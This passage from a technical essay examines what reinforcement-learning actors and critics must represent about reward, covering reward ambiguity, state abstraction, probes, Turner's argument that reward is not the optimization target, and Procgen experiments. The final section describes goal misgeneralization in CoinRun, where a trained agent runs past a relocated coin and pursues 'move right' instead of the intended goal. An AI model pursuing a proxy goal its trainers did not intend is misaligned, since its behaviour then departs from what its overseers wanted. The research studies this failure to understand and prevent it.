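All these equivalences hold for a fixed environment. Suppose the buttons give rewards of 0 and 1 in both rooms, and compare adding a reward of 10 for arriving in room A with adding a reward of 10 for using the first door. During training, the first door always leads to room A, so the two rewards agree on every sample, and both the actor and the critic receive identical data. If someone then swaps the rooms, the second door becomes the best choice under the reward for arriving in room A, while the first door remains the best choice under the reward for using it.

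Skalse and colleagues proved a strong general version of this, which holds for any training environment and any new one. For any choice of expected rewards for the states and actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function is equivalent to the true one in training and yields those values in the new environment. No method that relies on action values, advantages or policies from the training environment can rule that reward function out.

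The change in the environment can be small and subtle. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where an agent can choose to move up, down, left or right. In training the grid is slippery, so choosing right moves the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward might give 1 for each of these rightward moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards give the corresponding leftward moves the same values with opposite signs, each action has the same expected reward under both. On a grid that is not slippery, choosing right always moves the agent straight right, so the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −1.

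The theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. Restricting rewards to the current state and action removes redistribution, but some ambiguity remains. The original two-room reward, with 10 and 11 points on the buttons in room A, and the reward that gives 10 points for using the first door both meet this restriction. They have the same advantages in training but different best doors after the swap.

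Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because potential shaping depends on γ. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can go from a starting state to a final state either directly or through a middle state. Suppose we add γX to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract X from the reward for leaving it. At the original discount factor, these changes cancel. If the original discount factor is 0.9 and the new one is 0.99, they change the value of the route through the middle state by 0.9X − 0.99X = −0.09X, which is a loss of 90 points when X = 1,000 and a gain of 90 when X = −1,000. Because X can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change in the discount factor can reverse which route the agent prefers.

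These are worst-case results that allow rewards of any size and complexity. Skalse and Abate note that stronger guarantees may be possible if the true reward is likely to be simple or sparse and the inference method favours such rewards. That assumption could rule out a reward that adds an arbitrary 1,000 points and later takes them away. It would help less in distinguishing 10 points for arriving in room A from 10 points for using the first door, since both rules are equally simple.

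## What a policy network has to represent

In the two-room example, moving 10 points from the buttons in room A to its entrance changes the room's value but not the actor's exact gradient. Two actors that start from the same parameters and follow the exact gradients of the two rewards become identical networks, so no quantity inside them can equal room A's value under both rewards. The exact gradient therefore cannot force an actor to represent a state's value under its own reward. The actor may still compute something closely related, and an observer may be able to predict the value from the actor's activations.

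### Three questions in one

The claim that a policy network "must represent" some feature of the reward can answer any of three questions:

- **What does a best-performing policy need?** It needs a feature if every policy that lacks it earns a lower return.
- **What does training tend to build?** The answer depends on the data, the update rule, the architecture and the starting weights, as well as on the task.
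- **What can a probe find?** A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. It succeeds if the activations carry enough information about the quantity, whether or not the network uses that information.

Training can produce features that the best policy doesn't need. It can also fail to produce necessary ones, which makes the network perform badly. If a feature correlates with one that the network uses, a probe can find it even if the network never uses it.

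### Merging states

Researchers have long studied when an agent can treat several states as one, which they call state abstraction. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise a scheme that they published in 2006. It has five types of abstraction, which merge two states only if the states agree on

- the expected rewards and transition probabilities of every action
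- the action values under every policy
- the action values under an optimal policy
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

Each condition is weaker than the one above it, so it lets the agent merge more states. An optimal policy needs only the last condition. In a task with two actions, two merged states are always enough, however many states the task has. A critic for the same policy must distinguish any two states with different values.

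*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) illustrates the difference with a simulated taxi. The taxi moves on a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to a destination. The reward is −1 for each step and +20 for a delivery. The taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination give 500 possible states. Until the passenger is on board, the destination does not affect the best move, but a distant one lowers the state's value because the trip will take longer. A policy that ignores the destination until pick-up has to distinguish only 200 states.

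Jong and Stone also looked for this irrelevance in learned behaviour. They ran Q-learning, which learns action values, 25 times and tested statistically whether a single action was best for every destination. When the passenger was waiting at one of the landmarks, the destination was irrelevant everywhere on the grid, according to the test. When the passenger was on board, the destination mattered everywhere except in four squares where the layout makes north a best move for every trip.

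In a small grid world from Walsh and colleagues, the state consists of an X coordinate, a Y coordinate, a colour and a counter. The best action depends only on X, and its value depends on Y as well. The values of all the actions also depend on the colour, because one action has a larger penalty when the colour number is higher. None of these depends on the counter. An actor therefore needs to represent only X, a state-value critic needs X and Y, and a critic that predicts action values needs X, Y and the colour.

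### Enough to act on, too little to learn from

A description that is detailed enough to express the best policy may be too coarse to learn it from. Jong and Stone, who credit this point to McCallum, give an example with two starting states and two later states. From either starting state,

- action 1 pays 0 and leads to a later state where both actions pay 3
- action 2 pays 1 and leads to a later state where action 1 pays 0 and action 2 pays 1

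The best policy takes action 1 at the start, for a total of 3 instead of 2, and can then take action 2 in either later state. A network that implements this policy has to represent only whether it is at the first step or the second.

An agent that merges the two later states when it estimates values will still learn the wrong first action. It assigns the same future value v to both choices, so action 2 appears to be worth 1 + v and the other action only v. More generally, Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning and planning can settle on an inferior policy if the agent merges states solely because they share a best action, although methods that search directly for a policy may still work.

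Policy gradients with complete returns work in this example. If the actor starts by choosing each action with equal probability in every state, action 1 at the start gives an average return of 3 and action 2 gives 1.5, so the update favours action 1. The actor can't tell the later states apart, but the returns still reflect the difference. A separate critic that gives the later states their correct values of 3 and 0.5 would support the same comparison. If the actor and critic share the merged description and the agent bootstraps, the update favours action 2. The actor can ignore the distinction between the later states only because another part of the training process preserves it.

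The same gap can affect learned representations. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied training objectives that maximise mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They asked which of these objectives yield representations sufficient for both learning and expressing the best policy, and found that two popular ones can yield insufficient representations under mild assumptions about the task.

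### The assembly line

The critic needs everything the actor needs and more in the taxi example, but not in every task. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Correct decisions earn a higher reward than mistakes. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or when no parts are left. Lines differ in the number, order and specifications of their parts, and the agent can see all of these.

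Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation by two conditions. Let φ be the part of the network that turns an observation into an internal state, ω the parameters of the output layer that reads it, and ℓ the loss. The first condition is that the representation φ* costs nothing in performance:

min over ω of ℓ(ω, φ*) = min over ω and φ of ℓ(ω, φ)

The second is that φ* has as few internal states as any representation that meets the first.

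The actor needs at least two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake earns 0, and there is no discounting. With five parts on the line, the state value for a perfect inspector goes through 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the critic needs five internal states to track the number of parts left. It doesn't need to know whether the current part is defective, because a perfect inspector earns the point either way.

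Neither representation contains the other, since the actor's state doesn't show how many parts remain and the critic's doesn't show whether to accept the current one. Garcin and colleagues conclude that an actor with only the critic's states should reject everything, to avoid ending the episode. That is right if half the parts are defective, and it earns an average of 2.5 points out of 5. If only a fifth are defective, accepting everything does better on a line this short, but earns only about 2.7.

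They also argue that a shared network generally can't be optimal for both actor and critic. This follows from requiring the representation to be as small as possible. A shared network with ten internal states, one for each combination of parts left and current decision, would lose no performance in either role, but it would be larger than either role requires, which matters if the network's capacity is limited.

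The clean separation also holds only for a perfect inspector. Suppose half the parts are defective and an untrained actor accepts each part with probability 0.5. With five parts left, the state value is about 1.87 if the current part is good and 1.18 if it is defective, because the actor may accept the defective part and end the episode. Early in training, the critic therefore also needs the information about defects, but it stops needing it as the actor improves.

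### When a probe finds value in an actor that doesn't need it

A probe can partly predict state value from a network with only two states, "accept" and "reject". Suppose each line has two parts, and the first is defective 10% of the time and the last 90% of the time. Under perfect inspection, the state value is 2 at the first part and 1 at the last. When the actor is in its "reject" state, there is a 90% chance that it is inspecting the last part. A probe would therefore predict a value of 1.1 from "reject" and 1.9 from "accept", which would account for 64% of the variance in state value. If defects were equally common in both positions, a probe on the same actor would account for none of it.

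Garcin and colleagues prove a related result about game levels, which correspond to individual lines in this example. If lines differ in how often their parts are defective, even the smallest possible actor representation carries some information about which line the actor is on. They also found measurable information about state value in game-playing actors that shared no layers with a critic.

Training a probe introduces further ambiguity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the model it appears to reveal is in the network, the probe, or the two jointly. Researchers often respond by altering the representation and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. In the two-part example, switching the internal state from "reject" to "accept" would change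 the action. This would show that the actor uses its verdict on the part, but not whether it represents value.

### The argument that an actor need not represent state value

The results on baselines suggest an argument with three premises:

1. The expected update to the actor depends only on advantages.
2. The actor's performance depends only on its action probabilities.
3. Training favours only features that change those probabilities.

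If all three are true and state value does not affect which action is best, training does not push the actor to represent state value.

The premise about advantages holds for exact on-policy gradients, but it can fail when the agent reuses old data without full correction or bootstraps from an inaccurate critic. Even where it holds, the values of other states matter to the actor because advantages depend on differences in value between the states that the actions lead to, as with the doors in the two-room example.

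Performance depends only on action probabilities almost by definition, because the expected return is a function of the policy and the environment. This doesn't tell us what a network has to compute to produce the right probabilities. A lookup table can just store the best action for each state. But a network that plays a board game will meet positions it has never seen, and one way to choose a move is to estimate how good the resulting positions are.

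An actor that works this way may end up representing value quite fully. Suppose that all reward comes at the end of the episode, there is no discounting, and each action leads to a definite next state. Suppose also that the actor scores every possible next state with a single internal function v and uses the scores as logits. For the policy to be a softmax over the true action values, v must get the difference in value right for any two states that the actor must choose between. If the actor sometimes chooses between states B and C and sometimes between C and D, v must also get the difference between B and D right. When such choices link all the states, v equals the state value plus a single constant.

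Picking the best action requires much less than this, because the actor only has to identify the better action in each comparison. Other designs are also possible. The example shows that an actor may compute value to compare actions even though its training never directly rewards accurate value estimates.

### World models in agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues prove that some competent agents have to encode a good deal about their environment. Their agents receive a goal as an input, along with the history so far. A goal is a sequence of conditions, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of conditions in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible chance of success. If an agent achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of that chance for every goal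 up to depth n, then its policy determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.067 at a depth of 101 and 0.0067 at a depth of 10,001.

The proof shows how to extract the probabilities from the agent's choices. To estimate how often action a in state s leads to state s′, an observer gives the agent a goal that involves trying a in s 100 times. The agent can meet the goal by taking one opening action and then reaching s′ at most k times, or by taking a different opening action and then reaching s′ more than k times. Its opening action shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 upwards. The switch at 30 out of 100 tries gives the estimate of 0.3.

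Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe the full state and to agents that choose actions at random and have a failure rate below one half.

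An agent with an accurate model of the environment has the information to work out the value of any outcome for any stated goal. However, Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. Their setting also has no reward function, so the theorem establishes nothing about state value under a particular reward.

The result depends on the agent having many multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state need not encode any transition probability. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to succeed, which is compatible with any probability for a given transition. The theorem also does not apply to the two-state inspector or to most actors in the preceding sections, because each performs a single fixed task. It is more relevant to a language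 model that follows many different instructions, to the extent that the model is as competent as the theorem requires.

### Features that training leaves in place

The premise that training favours only useful features is the weakest of the three. Suppose that an internal feature z adds w(a) × z to the logit of each action a. By the chain rule, the gradient of the expected return J with respect to z in a given state is

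∂J/∂z = Σ_a w(a) × ∂J/∂h(a)

If z affects every logit equally, w(a) is the same for all actions, and the sum is zero because the components of the logit gradient sum to zero. The exact gradient therefore neither strengthens nor weakens such a feature directly. For example, a network may start with a signal for state value that moves all its logits up and down together. This signal has no effect on behaviour, and the plain policy gradient has no term that directly removes it. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights during training, would tend to weaken it.

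Training may also lead the network to use a value-related feature as a shortcut. In the two-part example, suppose an untrained actor accepts each part with probability 0.5 and cannot yet recognise defects. Averaged over good and defective parts, rejecting has an advantage of about −0.38 at the first part and +0.40 at the last. If the network already has a feature for the number of parts left, the update will connect that feature to the action "reject". Once the network can recognise defects, the feature is unnecessary, but it may remain.

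Such shortcuts can harm performance on new levels. Garcin and colleagues describe an actor that has learned to identify a line by the number of objects on it and apply a rule that works only on that line, such as rejecting the triangle. State value depends on everything still to come in a level, so it tends to differ between levels, and an actor that encodes it may also encode details specific to the training levels.

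In a shared network, the critic's gradient directly trains the shared layers to represent value, because baseline invariance does not apply to that gradient. If both paths from the maze junction become worth 100 more points, the average error there of an untrained critic that outputs 0 rises from 8 to 108, so its average gradient on the shared layers becomes 13.5 times as large. The overall level of return therefore affects layers that the actor uses, even though it cancels out of the actor's own update.

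### Turner's account of reward

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network, and that the trained network need not represent reward. In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led to the rubbish going into the bin, such as recognising and grasping it. They strengthen a calculation about the button only if it was already contributing to the robot's decisions.

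Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment, then training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. We can't tell from high reward alone whether the network represents reward, the goal, or red objects.

In the essay, Turner distinguishes what an agent values from what it represents. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent may not represent reward explicitly, and a probe could find an accurate prediction of reward in an agent that does not pursue it.

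Turner's essay originally held that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this claim as not generally true of policy gradients, and wrote instead that training uses reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. The original claim fails with a baseline of 8 at the maze junction, where going right earns a positive reward of 4 but becomes less likely. A 2023 note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment.

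One of the main replies to the claim that reward is not the optimization target comes from the writer Gwern, who objects that it is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms (cited in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, 2024). This is easiest to accept for agents that choose actions by predicting how much reward each would bring. Those agents have to represent reward every time they act, whereas an actor that only maps states to action probabilities does not need to.

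Another possible objection is that convergence theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that these theorems assume more exploration than a real agent could survive. The objection may fail even if an agent could explore that much, because the two-state inspector earns the highest possible return without any internal variable for reward. A guarantee of optimal behaviour is therefore not a guarantee that the network represents reward.

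*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes optimization by feedback, which changes an agent during training, from optimization by the agent itself, which tries to bring about some state of the world. Once training stops, only the second continues, but in an agent that keeps learning, both happen at once. On this reading, reward can be the target of the training process without being the target of the policy. A reviewer of Turner's essay similarly agrees that reward is not by definition the policy's target, but is open to arguments that it may become the target in practice.

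Language models complicate Turner's account because they are trained on a great deal of text about rewards and goals before reinforcement learning begins. The updates can then strengthen a concept of reward that the model already has, whereas an untrained robot would have to acquire one. Turner acknowledged in the essay that it did not analyse this case.

### Needs of the actor and the critic

The table lists only what each network must represent to perform well, not what it learns in training or what a probe can find in it. In the table, the actor is a best-performing policy, and the critic predicts that policy's state value.

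| Feature of the reward | Does the actor need it? | Does the critic need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between actions in a state | Yes, at least enough to identify the best action | No, only the value that results from the policy's choice |
| State value | No, though it may estimate the values of possible next states in order to compare actions | Yes |
| Exogenous reward | No, though the variable behind it may also affect which action is best | Yes, as far as the current state predicts it |
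| Time left in the episode | Only if it changes the best action: with one step left at the maze junction, the agent should go right, because it has no time to collect the 10 | Yes, whenever the remaining return depends on it |
| Scale of the reward | No, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best actions unchanged | Yes, because its predictions must grow by the same factor |

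## What trained game-playing actors and critics represent

Most experiments on trained actors and critics use Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates from random seeds. Levels of one game share rules but differ in layout, background and object positions. The agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image and picks one of 15 actions. In a common test, the agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, and researchers compare its score on those levels with its score on new ones. An actor that relies on details of the training levels will do badly on new ones.

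The standard agent is a single network with output heads for the actor and the critic. It trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that makes several passes over each batch of data and clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities. PPO usually uses generalised advantage estimation, which bootstraps. The clipping and bootstrapping make baseline invariance only approximate in these experiments.

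### Two levels with the same first move

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared two levels of the game Ninja. The opening screens show the agent, the bombs and a platform in the same arrangement, and differ only in background and wall colour. Moving right is the best action in both. A PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. The only reward is 10 for reaching the goal, so the first opening has the higher value.

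With a discount factor of 0.999, a common setting for these games, the two values are about 9.76 and 9.51 for an agent that always succeeds. Wasting one step would lower the value by about 0.0098 points in the first level and 0.0095 in the second. The values of the two openings differ by 0.25, but the losses from a wasted step differ by only 0.0003. The exact policy gradient at the opening depends only on the loss from a wasted step, not on the value itself.

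The opening screens of the two levels don't show how long each level is. To predict both values, a critic has to recognise the level, for instance by its background colour. In a shared network, the critic's loss trains the actor's layers to do the same, and Raileanu and Fergus argued that this makes the policy overfit. Their PPO agent, trained on 200 levels, gave the shorter level a higher value. Its value estimates also rose almost linearly during a Ninja episode, which suggests that it had information about the number of steps left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend.

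Their remedy, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), uses two networks. One predicts the state value. The other has a policy head and a second head that predicts the advantage of the sampled action, with the loss

(A_θ(s,a) − Â)²

where Â is the advantage estimate computed with the value network. The agent doesn't use the advantage head to choose actions. Its purpose is to train the layers that it shares with the policy head. An extended version, IDAAC, adds a discriminator that tries to tell, from the policy network's features, which of two observations in an episode came first. The policy network trains to make the discriminator fail, which discourages features that reveal how many steps remain.

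The scores below are averages over all 16 games and 10 training runs, as percentages of PPO's score. Phasic policy gradient is an earlier method that also separates the two networks.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared network | 100 | 100 |
| Phasic policy gradient | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Compared with phasic policy gradient, DAAC did best on new levels, where overfitting matters, and worse on the training levels. Using the discriminator to remove information about the time left added only 1.4 points on new levels, with a standard deviation between runs of about 6, so it made little measurable difference once the networks were separate.

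Two further comparisons on four games support the claim that value training did harm. In one, Raileanu and Fergus kept the separate critic but had the policy network predict value instead of the advantage. In the other, they added an advantage head to an ordinary shared network. Both versions did worse than DAAC on new levels.

In the same study, among PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels, those with larger value errors did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence, because the number of levels could cause both the larger errors and the better performance. Training on more levels gives a more general policy and makes the length of each level harder to memorise.

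Baseline invariance explains why an actor doesn't need the difference in value between the two Ninja levels, but not why an advantage head should help, since the policy gradient already contains the advantages. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledged that they had no firm theoretical argument for the advantage head. Their practical reason was that policy gradients are sparse and noisy, so an actor that learns from images may need an additional loss to learn useful features.

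### When value training helps the actor

A year earlier, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, had reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that actors on Procgen benefit greatly from value training. Their method alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, separate actor and critic networks train with PPO. After 32 rounds of this, an auxiliary phase trains an extra value head on the policy network, using all the data from those rounds, about 2.1 million time steps. The loss is

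½(V_θ(s) − target)² + β KL(π_old‖π_θ)

The first term trains the policy network to predict returns. The second keeps its action probabilities close to what they were before the phase. Like DAAC's advantage head, the extra head is used only to train the layers beneath it.

Over 100 million steps, this agent learned faster than PPO in nearly every game, but PPO with two separate networks did much worse than PPO with a shared one. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that sharing features between value and policy was critical on Procgen, though often unnecessary in tasks with simpler inputs. They judged that shared features mattered more on Procgen than a separate critic's greater accuracy.

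The actor and critic also needed different amounts of training on the same data. One epoch was almost always enough for the actor, while training on the value losses in the auxiliary phase helped for up to about six epochs. Running that phase too often hurt performance. A single network worked almost as well as two if the critic's gradient reached the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase.

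This is consistent with baseline invariance, which describes only the policy gradient, not the effects of other losses. A value loss can train a network to detect enemies, ledges and goals, and the policy can use those features to compare actions. The network might learn them too slowly from the policy gradient alone.

Later work explained the method's success differently. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) found that frequent value training with little reuse of data worked equally well, as long as the data stayed diverse and policy changes were strongly penalised. In the 2020 Procgen competition, the two teams that generalised best both used variants of the method, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). *DNA* (2022) also trains separate networks and then transfers value features to the actor, but it separates them because the two learning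 tasks have different noise levels.

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the problem to memorisation by the critic. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the critic's loss for pairs of states. When the similarity is high, a step that improves the value estimate for one state also improves it for the other. In four games, the average similarity fell as the number of training levels rose, which suggests that the critic was fitting states one by one.

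The solution was to keep a shared network but update the critic less often and with more data. This raised the cosine and improved scores on both training and new levels. A shared network can therefore generalise well if its critic is trained on enough varied data.

### Four measures of information

These studies inferred what the networks represented mostly from scores and predictions. In 2025, Garcin and colleagues measured it more directly. They trained shared and decoupled versions of PPO, phasic policy gradient, and the method from Moon and colleagues, then estimated how much information the features contained at the end of training.

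Mutual information has the definition

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an agent is equally likely to be in any of 200 levels, features that identify the level exactly carry log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, of information about it. Features that narrow the choice to 100 levels carry 1 bit.

In the table, Z stands for a network's features at one time step and Z′ for its features at the next. L is the level, A is the action taken between the two steps, and V is the discounted return the agent went on to receive. The percentages compare each decoupled PPO network with the shared one.

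| Measure | What the features reveal when it is high | Decoupled actor | Decoupled critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;L) | Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z;V) | How much return is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z,Z′);A) | Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z;Z′) | Whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues estimated these quantities by sampling 4,096 time steps and comparing the distances between neighbouring points. This method doesn't train a probe, so no probe could have learned the answer itself. However, the method still detects information that the network may never use.

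Three of the four changes in the actor fit a network that specialises in choosing actions. It carries less information about the level, more about actions and almost none about which features follow which. The fourth change fits less easily, because the decoupled actor carried 37% more information about returns than the shared network did, even though a perfect actor on the assembly line didn't need state value.

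The reduction in level information matters because it limits overfitting. Garcin and colleagues proved that the expected difference between returns on training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² × I(Z;L) / |L|)

where |L| is the number of training levels, Z the actor's features, and D a constant at least twice the largest absolute state value. Reducing the level information by 20% lowers this limit by about 11%. The actual gap may be well below the limit and need not shrink in proportion.

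### Where the extra value information came from

Features can't contain more information about the return than the observations they come from. Garcin and colleagues therefore divided the information in the actor's features by the information in the observations O:

fraction extracted = I(Z;V) / I(O;V)

The shared network extracted 89.3% of the value information in the screens it encountered, and the decoupled actor extracted 90.1%, a difference well within the standard errors of 2 and 4 points. The decoupled actor's screens contained more value information, about 36% more if the averages across games can be combined in this way, but the actor had not become better at extracting it.

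The fraction of level information that the actor extracted fell from 65.2% to 52.3%. This 20% relative fall matches the whole fall in the table, so the actor did extract less of what the screens revealed about the level. With phasic policy gradient, however, decoupling raised the fraction from 70.0% to 75.5%. In that method, value training still influences the actor after the networks are separated.

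These results agree with baseline invariance in one respect, since the actor did not extract a larger share of the value information when the critic's loss stopped training its layers. But the share did not shrink either. Even without direct value training, the actor retained about 90% of the information about the return in the screens. The true percentage may be lower, because the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in images, which inflates the extracted fraction.

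Garcin and colleagues concluded that the critic influences which data the agent collects. They considered two ways for a separate critic to affect the actor's features:

- the critic changes the policy, which then visits states with more information relevant to the critic
- the advantages teach the actor to extract what the critic extracts

The stable fraction is evidence against the second explanation, at least for PPO. The first was tested by giving the critic an extra loss called MICo, which arranges the critic's features so that distances between them reflect differences in state value. In most cases, the observations the agent collected then contained more information about returns. When the extra loss concerned the environment's dynamics instead, they contained more information about actions.

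Garcin and colleagues attribute the critic's influence on the policy to its role as a baseline in the actor's objective. But a pure baseline doesn't change the average on-policy update, so if the critic does influence the policy, it must do so in some other way, and PPO allows several.

Bootstrapping is the most direct way for the critic's errors to affect the actor. With Garcin and colleagues' settings (λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999), the weights on the critic's errors at later states add up to about 0.98 in a long episode. If the critic overrates a whole region of a game, nearly the full error is added to the estimated advantages of the actions that lead there.

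Clipping and sampling noise, which can also make the choice of baseline matter, are two other possible routes.

The shared and decoupled PPO agents differed in training schedule as well as architecture, which further complicates the comparison. The shared network trained for three epochs on each batch, while the decoupled actor trained for one and its critic for nine. A policy that plays better will also reach different screens, even if the critic has no particular tendency to steer it toward informative ones.

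The MICo experiment avoids this problem because the agents with and without the extra loss used the same schedule. Adding MICo to the critic also tended to lower the score, so better play can't explain the extra value information. These results make it credible that the critic influences data collection, but they don't show how.

Researchers could investigate how the critic changes the data by training a decoupled agent on complete returns, with a single unclipped update per batch, and varying the critic's extra loss. This would rule out any effect from bootstrapping or clipping. If the critic still changed the data, and the change shrank as batches grew larger, sampling noise would be the likely cause.

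Other evidence points to data collection. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, found that smaller actors generally performed worse and led to overfitted critics. One of the main causes they identified was poor data collection, which resulted from critics underestimating values. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (2021) had reported that actors could be 70–97% smaller without losing performance when their size was tuned for each task.

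The two findings are compatible if a small network can express a good policy but collects worse data while learning it. But they are only indirect evidence about baselines. Three of the algorithms in the 2021 study, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, train the actor to choose actions that have high values under the critic. Baseline invariance doesn't protect such an actor from errors in how the critic compares actions.

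### Conflicting results on separate networks

Garcin and colleagues found that separating PPO's actor and critic networks, with no extra loss on the actor, improved scores on both training and new levels. The agent with separate networks also outscored one with a shared network that had four times as many parameters. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found that separation alone hurt performance.

The training schedule is a plausible reason for the conflict. Cobbe and colleagues tuned ordinary PPO to three epochs for both the actor and the critic, but their later experiments suggested that the actor needs only one and the critic needs more. Garcin and colleagues set the number of epochs separately for each network. The studies also differed in length, at 100 million and 25 million steps respectively. Running plain separation under both schedules, with everything else fixed, would show whether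 the earlier actors failed because they lacked value features or because of the schedule.

The same explanation may apply to the advantage head. Raileanu and Fergus introduced it because separating the actor and critic alone had failed for Cobbe and colleagues, but Raileanu and Fergus also trained the critic more than the actor. Both of their ablations kept an extra prediction head on the policy network, so they don't show how the method would perform without one. When Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to decoupled PPO, it made no noticeable difference.

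In one exception, applying MICo to the critic lowered PPO's scores, but combining it with advantage prediction on the actor sharply improved them and reduced the value information in the collected observations. An advantage head may therefore help to offset a critic's influence on the data, even if it is unnecessary in an ordinary decoupled agent. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) still uses one, adopting Raileanu and Fergus's design for their original reason, to train an agent that has to generalise to new tasks.

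The dispute over value training has a more substantial resolution. Garcin and colleagues split the value information in the features into two parts:

I(Z;V) = I(Z;V | L) + [I(Z;L) − I(Z;L | V)]

The first term measures how much information the features give about the return once the level is known. The bracket measures the part specific to levels. A visible goal nearby predicts a high return in any level, but a black background predicts one only if the training levels happen to have that pattern. Training the value function on small batches can reward the network for learning about backgrounds. Large, varied batches make general features more useful.

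Garcin and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of data in each auxiliary phase of phasic policy gradient. The actor's score and its value information rose only when value training used large, diverse batches. The rise in level information came mainly from the extra gradient updates.

Neither the value information nor the level information an actor extracts predicts performance by itself. Decoupled phasic policy gradient extracts more of the level information than shared PPO, 75.5% against 65.2%, but generalises better. Decoupled PPO with MICo on the actor extracts 98.6% of the value information and 84.7% of the level information, but using MICo on the actor generally lowered performance. Garcin and colleagues suggest that actors benefit from learning features that hold across levels, whether they concern value, dynamics or something else.

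### The coin and the wall

An actor and a critic can also respond to different features of a game while sharing most of a network. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

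The actor retained some sensitivity to the coin, missing it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin had no significant effect at any stage.

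They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic rated highest, it should have stayed by the wall or come back to it. Instead, all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through.

Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn different rules when more than one fits the training data. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to assign high value to being at the wall.

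Another explanation is that the actor and critic had to learn different things. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, the state value for an agent that always succeeds is about 9.05 when the coin is 100 steps away and 9.90 when it is 10 steps away. Wasting a step lowers the value by about 0.009 points at 100 steps and 0.010 at 10 steps. The critic therefore has to learn a value that rises toward the end of the level, while the difference between moving right and wasting a step hardly changes. Because of baseline invariance, the actor's average update depends on this difference and not on the rise in value.

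During training, the agent also never stood to the right of the wall, because the wall was solid and the coin ended the episode. The actor therefore received no comparison that could teach it whether to turn back from there. Always moving right fits every comparison it did receive, while the critic's targets fit a rule that gives higher values near the wall. Even an actor and critic with identical inductive biases could disagree beyond the wall, because they learned different functions from data that didn't include that region.

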